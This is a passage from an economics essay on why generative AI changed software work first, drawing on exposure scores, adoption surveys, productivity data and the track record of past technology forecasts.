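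They then checked four sets of exposure scores, including one by Eloundou and co-authors, against actual use. Depending on the set, the scores explained 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations (correlations of about 0.22 to 0.73) and 7% to 44% across tasks. The best scores were therefore a useful guide to actual use, while the worst were little better than guessing.

Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. A payroll clerk, for example, may be forbidden to paste colleagues' salaries into a chatbot. Occupations where workers used AI more than predicted tended to give them a lot of freedom in how they did the job. In most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI, so people with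 the same work, and therefore the same score, often differed in whether they used it.

Eloundou and colleagues predicted in 2023 that adoption would vary between sectors because of data, regulation and "the distribution of power and interests", none of which their raters scored.

### Clinics and factories

Hospitals ranked high on exposure, yet health care uses AI only slightly more than businesses overall. In the Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. By 1 November, under the new wording, the figures were 25.3% and 25.0%. Kent Applied averaged 12 weeks of surveys at a time to smooth out such jumps, and found that the sector's lead shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8 in under a year. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and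 other outpatient care.

Part of the gap arises because a large hospital and a two-person clinic each count as one firm, and because the sector also includes child care. But the scoring method also overstated what AI could quickly do in medicine. In one worked example, raters were to label prescribing drugs for allergies as exposed with added software, although, according to the explanation, a person would still have to use judgement and make the final decision. That requirement has made a large difference in radiology. Bick and colleagues also found low use in work involving care or safety, and suggest that liability may be one reason.

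Manufacturers mostly use AI away from the production line. Just under 5% said they used it when the Census Bureau asked about producing goods or services, but about 12% did after the Bureau changed the question in November 2025 to cover any business function. Among professional firms, whose product is mostly documents and advice, the increase was proportionally much smaller, from about 23% to 33%. Across all sectors, the most common uses among firms using AI were sales and marketing (52%), business strategy (45%) and IT (41%), according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

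Manufacturing workers, unlike manufacturing firms, use generative AI at close to the national average rate. Allen's figures imply that about 40% of them used it at work in November 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Most work for large companies, which are likelier to have adopted AI, and many of those employees have desk jobs. The low exposure score for manufacturing describes shop-floor work better. Another example given to raters was an inspector who adjusts, cleans or repairs faulty products, which they were to label as not exposed because the work is manual. A manufacturer can therefore count as an early adopter without any change in how its machines run.

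### Hours a week

According to Allen, 41% of American workers had used generative AI at work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over.

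If generative AI saved 41% of workers one hour in a 40-hour week, and they spent it on more work of the same kind, national output per hour would rise by roughly 1%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release. The one-hour saving is an assumption, but the result is close to what executives report. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a revised version of the survey by Yotzov and co-authors, in which 78% of firms used AI and executives estimated that it had added 0.2 points a year to productivity growth.

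In the earlier version, 89% of executives said AI had not affected productivity at their own firm over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. A few firms with large gains can still produce a small average gain.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole country in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026. They found that most firms used AI little or not at all, that its effect on national productivity had so far been small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

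All these figures describe weaker models than those now in use. Carollo and co-authors finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. AI companies have since released models that can complete much longer tasks on their own, especially in software. A finding of small effects in early 2026 is good evidence of what firms had gained by then, but weaker evidence of what they will gain in 2027.

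### Why software came first

Software is the clearest case of heavy use. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified conversations with Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. In August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use on Claude's website, although only a few per cent of workers have such jobs. Firms that connected Claude directly to their own programs handed over whole tasks in 77% of that use, compared with about half of conversations on the website.

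The 36% probably overstates programmers' share of the total. Software classifies the conversations without knowing the user's occupation, so an accountant who asks for a short program may count as a programmer. Bick and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's data, where more than 15% of chats were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Claude was also especially popular with programmers, whereas Chatterji and colleagues (2025), who studied ChatGPT for OpenAI, found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming. But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, which asks people their jobs, computer-related occupations are among the heaviest users of generative AI.

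Programmers gained early partly because they can test what they get. Suppose that a job takes an hour by hand, that AI produces a draft in five minutes, and that the draft is right 70% of the time. A programmer runs automatic tests, which take a minute, and asks for another draft if they fail. At 70%, it takes 1.43 attempts on average, so the job takes about nine minutes. A lawyer who asks for a memo has to read the cases it cites, which might take 30 minutes per draft, so the same job takes 50 minutes. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the programmer saves 85% of the hour and the lawyer 17%. (These figures are invented, and tests in real projects miss some errors.)

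The information an AI assistant needs for programming is also already where the assistant can read it, because a program's code, change history and bug reports are files on the programmer's computer. In most other jobs, much of what a worker knows is in conversations, on paper or in systems that don't connect to each other. Appel and colleagues found signs that a lack of such information held back complex uses of AI, and they expect some firms to need costly work on their data before they can use AI in these ways. Software firms had already made much of the complementary investment, because programmers working in teams needed tests and shared records long before AI could use them.

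Many programmers can also choose their own tools, so they can start using an AI assistant the same day, without waiting for another department to change its procedures. This fits the finding that use is higher than predicted where workers have more freedom. In the Census Bureau's data, workers used AI at some firms that had not formally adopted it.

Almost no programmers need a licence, and no law requires a qualified person to sign off on most software. Exceptions, such as software in aircraft and medical devices, have their own rules and approval procedures, and the general figures on programming are of little use for understanding them.

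Eloundou and colleagues ranked programming near the top for exposure in 2023, when programmers were already using an assistant called GitHub Copilot. Forecasters in 2013 had no such example, and nobody then could have been sure that a machine would learn to write code. But automatic tests, shared files and the absence of licensing requirements were already familiar features of the work, and they were good reasons to expect software to change quickly if machines gained that ability.

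### The information sector's productivity

Output per worker in the American information sector rose by 13.7% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports these figures but says only that an effect of AI "seems possible". If AI did cause the rise, the sector with the highest adoption is also the first to show a visible productivity gain from AI.

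Output per worker in the sector had already risen by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, so about six points of its growth need a new explanation. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the same data imply that in early 2024 each of them produced about $585,000 a year after adjusting for inflation, against $143,000 for the average worker. The sector therefore accounts for about 7% of national output. Six extra points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, which was about one point above its own average.

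There are at least three other explanations for those six points. The information sector includes data centres, which have few staff and a lot of equipment, and firms have been building them so quickly that output per worker would rise even if nobody in the sector used AI. Companies that make AI models have also grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues, so some of the gain may come from selling AI rather than using it. Output per worker also rises, at least for a while, when firms cut staff for any reason. Separating these explanations would require records of individual firms that used AI to different degrees.

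Financial results also suggest that the makers of AI are ahead. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest American technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index, as Orrell reports. The makers of computers were ahead in the 1990s too, but productivity growth also sped up in the industries that used computers heavily.

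In Europe, Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for an association of chambers of commerce, found that higher AI adoption went with higher output per worker between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for software that recognises images and software that automates office or factory processes. However, Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to buy AI in the first place, so this link cannot show how much of the difference AI made.

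Employment has changed even less. When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total staff, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In every sector except information, at least 92% reported no change. Total staff can stay the same while who gets hired changes, and Carollo and co-authors point to some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

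### What executives expect next

The executives also expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. In the revised survey, the average forecast across the four countries was 0.6 points a year.

Some American firms in the revised survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If output per worker is $143,000, a 0.6% gain is worth about $860 in the first year, less than half the cost. After three years of such gains, output per worker would be about $2,600 a year higher. Spending and gains will differ greatly between firms, but on these averages the yearly benefit would take about three years to exceed one year's spending.

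Executives may be better placed to forecast than the outside experts of earlier decades, because each was asked about a single firm they help run. But they may feel pressure to sound enthusiastic about AI, as Allen points out, and few had seen any effects on which to base an estimate.

The executives' ranking of sectors differs from the exposure scores on job losses. Executives in information and communications expected some of the largest productivity gains, as the scores would suggest, but those in hotels and restaurants, wholesale and retail expected the largest job losses. Hotels and restaurants are last in Ramp's records, and dishwashers, short-order cooks and dining-room attendants are among the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. The executives may be thinking of bookings, orders and customer enquiries, which a language model can handle, or of robots and other kinds of AI that the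 raters in 2023 left out.

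## What the cases share, and how to forecast a sector better

The table compares the eight cases. The sector that "led" is the one where someone first measured a large change in use, productivity, prices or jobs.

| Case | Expected first | What led | Missed constraint | Could forecasters have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors, 1880–1930 | Small users of power | Printers in adoption, power-hungry industries near dams in productivity | Factory layout, cost of supply | Layout by 1901, the date of cheap power hardly |
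| Electricity outside factories, 1882–1955 | Farms and small towns | Cities | Cost of a mile of line | Yes |
| Computers, 1945–1980 | Science, then factories | Clerical work in large organisations | Physical objects are harder to process than data on cards | Partly |
| Computers and productivity, 1987–2005 | Heavy buyers of computers | Shops, wholesalers and brokers | Competition, time to rebuild stores | For shops, yes |
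| Computers in schools and hospitals | Both | Neither became cheaper to run | Payment rules, children's need for supervision | Yes |
| Internet, 1995–2010 | Trade between businesses, groceries, cars | Travel agents, music, classified advertising | State laws, delivery costs, older electronic links | Mostly |
| AI forecasts before 2022 | Driving, routine work, radiology | Writing and programming | Law and liability, supply of examples to learn from | Law yes, examples hardly |
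| Generative AI, 2023–2026 | Office work, including hospitals | Software | Cost of checking, rules on privacy and sign-off | Mostly, though it is early to judge |

### Cost, law and who decides

Most of the technologies did roughly what forecasters said they would, so few of these errors came from machines that did not work. Two exceptions were computer translation, which nobody in 1964 knew how to do well, and driverless trucks, which took longer to prove safe than their makers had hoped.

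Errors about cost are the easiest to avoid, because prices are usually public. Anyone could have divided the cost of a mile of power line by three farms, or the hourly cost of a van and driver by three deliveries. Cost barriers also fall gradually. Each drop in the price, or in the interest rate on a loan, brings in a few more customers, so a forecaster who predicts the price fairly accurately will also be close on the date of adoption.

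In a state that bars driverless trucks, improving the trucks doesn't make them legal, so a forecaster can't use engineering progress to predict when they will be allowed. Legal protections can also last for decades and still be overridden quickly. Laws have protected American car dealers since the 1930s, but a bankruptcy court ended a quarter of Chrysler's dealer contracts within weeks.

Other forecasters misjudged who decides whether a technology is adopted. Electronic health records were legal and affordable, but the doctors who had to buy them kept little of the savings. Air traffic control had a single buyer, while debit cards needed thousands of shops and banks to agree. A forecaster would have needed to list everyone who had to agree and what each stood to gain, because prices and laws would not have revealed this problem.

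Some forecasters also assumed that a new technology replaces the old one. Both supporters and opponents of the railways expected trains to replace horses, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko notes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, 75 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Trains carried more goods, and horses had to haul those goods to the station. Odlyzko says that forecasters have also wrongly expected communication to replace travel for some two centuries, when people who communicate more also travel more. The use of cheques and medical scans likewise grew when computers made them cheaper to process.

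Eight cases can't show how often forecasters go wrong. For that, somebody has to score a whole list.

### Scoring whole lists

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is to be expected, because an effect requires more steps. A forecast that the telephone will empty the cities can come true only if the telephone works, people buy it, and its owners then move out. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the first would happen 70% of the time and all three 34%. A forecast of which sector will change first depends on at least as many steps, and on how the same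 steps go in the other sectors.

Wise also found that general technical expertise helped weakly at best, and that expertise in the specific field did not help. This may be because, in many of the eight cases, the expert lacked a fact from outside their field, though the lack of correlation could have other causes. An electrical engineer knew about motors but not farm incomes, and a computer scientist had no special knowledge of insurance policies. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so scepticism is not a safe default.

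The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of at least "good", the threshold for counting as accurate.

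Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. If we assume the fields were of equal size, computers and communication would account for about nine of the 45 successes, and about 41% of the forecasts in the other eight fields would have been right.

Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. It probably helped, but so did the broad wording of the forecasts. One of the four best-rated forecasts in the book was the pervasive business use of computers, which had come true by 2000 and would have done so whether shops, banks or steelworks had adopted them first. A score of 80% on such forecasts is no evidence that anyone could predict the order in which sectors would adopt computers.

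Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, raises further doubts about what the 45% means. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether 45% is impressive. Many of the items were vague, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and the judges disagreed most about those.

Muehlhauser's main criticism is that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They may have meant only that each item was quite likely, but their book also lists 25 "less likely" items, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%, which suggests they thought the items on the main list were likelier than that.

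The cost of overconfidence is easy to calculate with the Brier score, which forecasters of weather and politics use. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave all 100 items a 90% chance, and saw 45 come true, would score:

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

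Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25.

A forecaster's score also depends heavily on who does the grading. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil credit him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. The blogger Dan Luu graded the same list at 7%, and gave several other well-known futurists 10% or lower. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* grades three science-fiction writers more generously, crediting Isaac Asimov with about half of his predictions and Robert Heinlein with about 35%.

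Unlike Wise, Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a subject, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, predicted much better than general futurists. But Luu admits to picking the good predictors from memory, and people remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Wise's sample is less prone to this bias. The two findings may also concern different kinds of prediction, because the Microsoft leaders were forecasting an industry they were helping to run.

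### Exposure multiplied by time

Economists who estimate AI's effect on the whole economy often start from tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) uses Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is the share of the economy's tasks that it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

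Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, to be exposed to AI. He assumed that using it would be worth the money for 23% of these within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27% on tasks like these. Labour is a little over half of the cost, so the total saving was about 14.4%:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

The 23% figure affects the result most, and it came from a study of image-recognition software. If firms used AI on every exposed task, the same calculation would give 2.9%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework to a wider range of occupations, using more recent studies.

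The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the method omits the most important channels. For example, the essay estimates that productivity growth could double if scientists in many fields came to rely on computing power. That would transform the national total. Its effect on the order of sectors is less clear, although those that depend on new discoveries, such as drug makers, would presumably move up.

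For a forecast about sectors, a more immediate gap is time. Acemoglu fixes a period of ten years for the whole economy, but sectors need different periods to rebuild. Suppose that sector A has 80% of its tasks exposed and needs 15 years to rebuild around the technology, while sector B has 50% exposed and needs three. An exposed task costs 90% less once the technology does it, and each sector adopts at a steady rate. Then, until the rebuilding is finished:

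saving in year t = exposed share × 90% × t / years needed to rebuild

| Year | Saving in sector A | Saving in sector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% |
| 5 | 24% | 45% |
| 10 | 48% | 45% |
| 15 | 72% | 45% |

A ranks first by exposure score and eventually saves more, but B is ahead until A passes 45%, after about 9.4 years. In total savings since the start, B stays ahead for 17.5 years.

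The crossing point is 15 years × 50% / 80%, so A overtakes B after 9.4 years whether the technology saves 90% on each task or only 30%. In this simple case, then, a forecaster who finds out how good the technology is will learn how large the savings will be, but not the order in which they arrive. The order depends on the exposed shares and rebuilding times of A and B. Researchers have put a great deal of effort into measuring exposed shares and much less into measuring rebuilding times.

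Real adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On such a curve, A would save even less in its first years, then overtake B a little sooner.

### Four questions for a forecaster

The remaining numbers in the calculation come from ordinary facts about a sector, and a forecaster can look for them one at a time.

| Question | What the answer changes | Where to look |
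|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who keeps the saving? | How much of the sector adopts at all | Payment rules, contracts |
| Who must approve? | The year in which adoption starts | Statutes, licences, insurance policies |
| What must firms rebuild? | The years from start to finish | Age of buildings and software, number of new firms |
| Can someone check the output cheaply? | The saving on each task | Time that people spend on review |

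Each answer can change which sector leads. If half of sector B's firms never adopt because the saving would go to their customers' insurers, B's saving stops at 22.5% and A overtakes it after 4.7 years. If B needs a regulator's approval that takes four years, A leads at first, B passes it just before year six, and A passes B again at year 9.4. If approval takes more than about 6.4 years, B never leads.

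A sector rebuilds faster when new firms can enter it, because they have nothing to rebuild. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used census records to follow American employers through the spread of computers. Firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while firms that existed before then employed 5.7 million fewer people than at the start. Five years after opening, each year's new firms together still had about 80% of their initial jobs. Computers did not cause all of this shift, since new firms replace old ones even without a new technology. But where new firms can't replace old ones, as in a sector with a fixed number of licences, change has to wait for the existing firms to rebuild.

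Esposito and Zhang also give a formula that shows why checking matters. A firm will use AI on a task if:

cost of computing, including failed attempts + cost of review and correction < cost of a person doing it

In an invented example, a person does a task in an hour for $40. AI does it for $5 of computing, and a colleague takes 15 minutes, costing $10, to check the result. The firm pays $15 and saves 62.5%. If the check takes 45 minutes, the firm pays $35 and saves 12.5%. Even if computing were free, the firm would save only 25%, because the longer check would still cost $30. Cheaper models therefore help most in sectors that can already check results quickly. Results from better models may also need less checking, but where a law or an insurer requires a qualified person to look at everything, the cost of that person's time limits the saving.

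A forecaster should also ask what happens to demand when the price falls. If customers buy much more, as doctors did with scans, a sector can save a lot on each item and still employ as many people as before. That is a reason to forecast costs and jobs separately.

These questions come from the eight cases, so their fit with those cases proves little. A fairer test would be to give them to people who did not know the outcomes, or to apply them now and wait for the results. In 2013, they would have put writing ahead of driving only for someone who already believed that machines would learn to write. They also would not have helped record companies foresee free copying, which came from outside the trade and did not depend on a decision by anyone in it.

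The studies of scoring suggest that a forecast should name the measure (adoption, intensity or transformation), the date and a probability, so that people who disagree on other points can agree afterwards on whether it came true.

### Is AI faster?

All of this assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the strongest statement of that view. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products that companies build with it, the decision to use those products, and the slower change in how people work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

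In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument and compared it with its main rival, AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027 and goes on to surpass people at everything. The original essay gives a median outcome but no probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score for it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say many heads of AI companies hold the opposing view, which they describe as a belief that superintelligence will sweep aside every obstacle. Their counterexample is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. If, for illustration, discovery takes four years and trials six, and AI cuts discovery time by 90%, a new drug arrives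 after 6.4 years instead of ten. Shortening the wait much further would require changing the trials, which Kapoor and colleagues think regulators should consider.

The argument that AI will transform sectors quickly doesn't depend on superintelligence. Much of the delay with earlier technologies came from co-invention by their users. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but AI can write the program that connects it to a firm's old database and draft the new procedures. So one might expect AI to shorten the rebuilding it requires.

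In the two-sector example, suppose that sector A's 15 years consist of six for software and records, four for approvals and five for buildings and training, and that AI cuts the first part by 80%. A then needs 10.2 years, and its saving at year five rises from 24% to 35%. B still leads at first, but A overtakes it after 6.4 years. For A to lead from the start while B still took three years, A would have to finish in less than 4.8 years, and approvals, buildings and training alone take nine. If AI speeds up both sectors in the same proportion, the same sequence happens sooner.

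So the order in which sectors change should be more stable than the dates, unless AI also shortens the work of regulators and builders, which it might. Agents that can plan and carry out long projects could prepare an application for approval in days, and a regulator could use them to read it. Whether an agency would accept that depends on who has the authority to decide.

### Four technologies on one clock

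Esposito and Zhang compare adoption speeds by counting years from the first usable product. For electricity they start with the power line from Niagara in 1896, for personal computers with the first mass-market machines in 1977, and for the internet with its commercial opening in 1995. For generative AI they start with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

| Technology | Share reached | Years since the start |
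|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 10% of factory power | 8 |
| Personal computers | 25% of workers | 7 |
| Personal computers | 46% of workers | 16 |
| Internet | 42% of workers | 6 |
| Generative AI | 33% of workers | 5 |
| Generative AI | 45% of workers | 7 |

By this measure, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. Esposito and Zhang call this fast "but not without precedent". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel reached a similar view without using this measure. He told other historians in November 2026 that people were taking up the tools in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

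How quickly each technology seems to have spread depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-2 makes generative AI look slower, because few people had any use for the odd text it produced and most workers had never heard of it. Counting from ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years. The internet took six years to reach 42%, and computers took 12 to reach 46% even when the count begins with the IBM PC in 1981. The count for electricity starts at Niagara, 14 years after Edison's first power station, which makes motors seem to have spread faster than they did.

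The electricity figure also differs from the others because it measures intensity, as a share of power, while they count anyone who uses the technology at work. A worker who tries a chatbot already has a computer and an internet connection, so the new tool is very easy to pick up. Such quick adoption is compatible with slow rebuilding, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect both.

### Which forecasts of AI were too low

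The writer Benjamin Todd checked about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

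| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
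| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on national output and employment by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

The errors are largest in forecasts of what AI models can do. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too low by a factor of three, though it was higher than most. In late 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The forecast of how much work people would do with AI was too low by a factor of 1.4. Forecasts that output and employment would hardly change were right.

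This is only weak evidence against Wise's finding that forecasters did worse on effects than on technology. "No large effect within 18 months" is an easy forecast to get right for almost any technology, and we can infer little from it about the next ten years. The misses on capability may also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so in his own forecasts he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Underestimating the pace makes the forecast too low on every test.

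Some forecasts were too high. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised that to about 75%. The scenario was still much closer to the truth than the median expert's forecast, although many readers had thought it absurdly fast. Its revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion.

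AI researchers expect a long delay between machines being able to do work and employers using them for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the survey a year before. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, and the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. But the gap shows that researchers do not assume employers will use machines for work as soon as machines can do it.

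Kapoor and colleagues think the tests also exaggerate progress because most set tasks with answers a computer can check. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Those trials ended by July 2026, and companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not last. If agents remain worse at open-ended work, that is another reason to expect AI to transform sectors with checkable work first. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts most of these points about tests and slow institutions but still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change.

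### What payrolls can tell

Esposito and Zhang also modeled how fast and slow diffusion would affect employment. In their model, the computing that AI needs for a given result falls by a third, and firms need time to find customers for the extra output. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours drop by 4.6% immediately and recover in about three years. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23%.

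American payrolls up to the first quarter of 2026 show no sudden drop, and the researchers rule one out. Workplaces that opened before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 14.7% of 2019 employment in industries with above-average exposure to AI and 12.5% in those with below-average exposure, a difference well within the margin of error. Overall, new workplaces added more jobs than the older ones lost.

A fall of 0.23% is too small to detect, so slow diffusion and no effect would look the same in these figures, as Esposito and Zhang point out. They expect a difference to appear first within occupations, among people looking for their first job. The evidence there is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or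 hours in Danish records two years after adoption, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.
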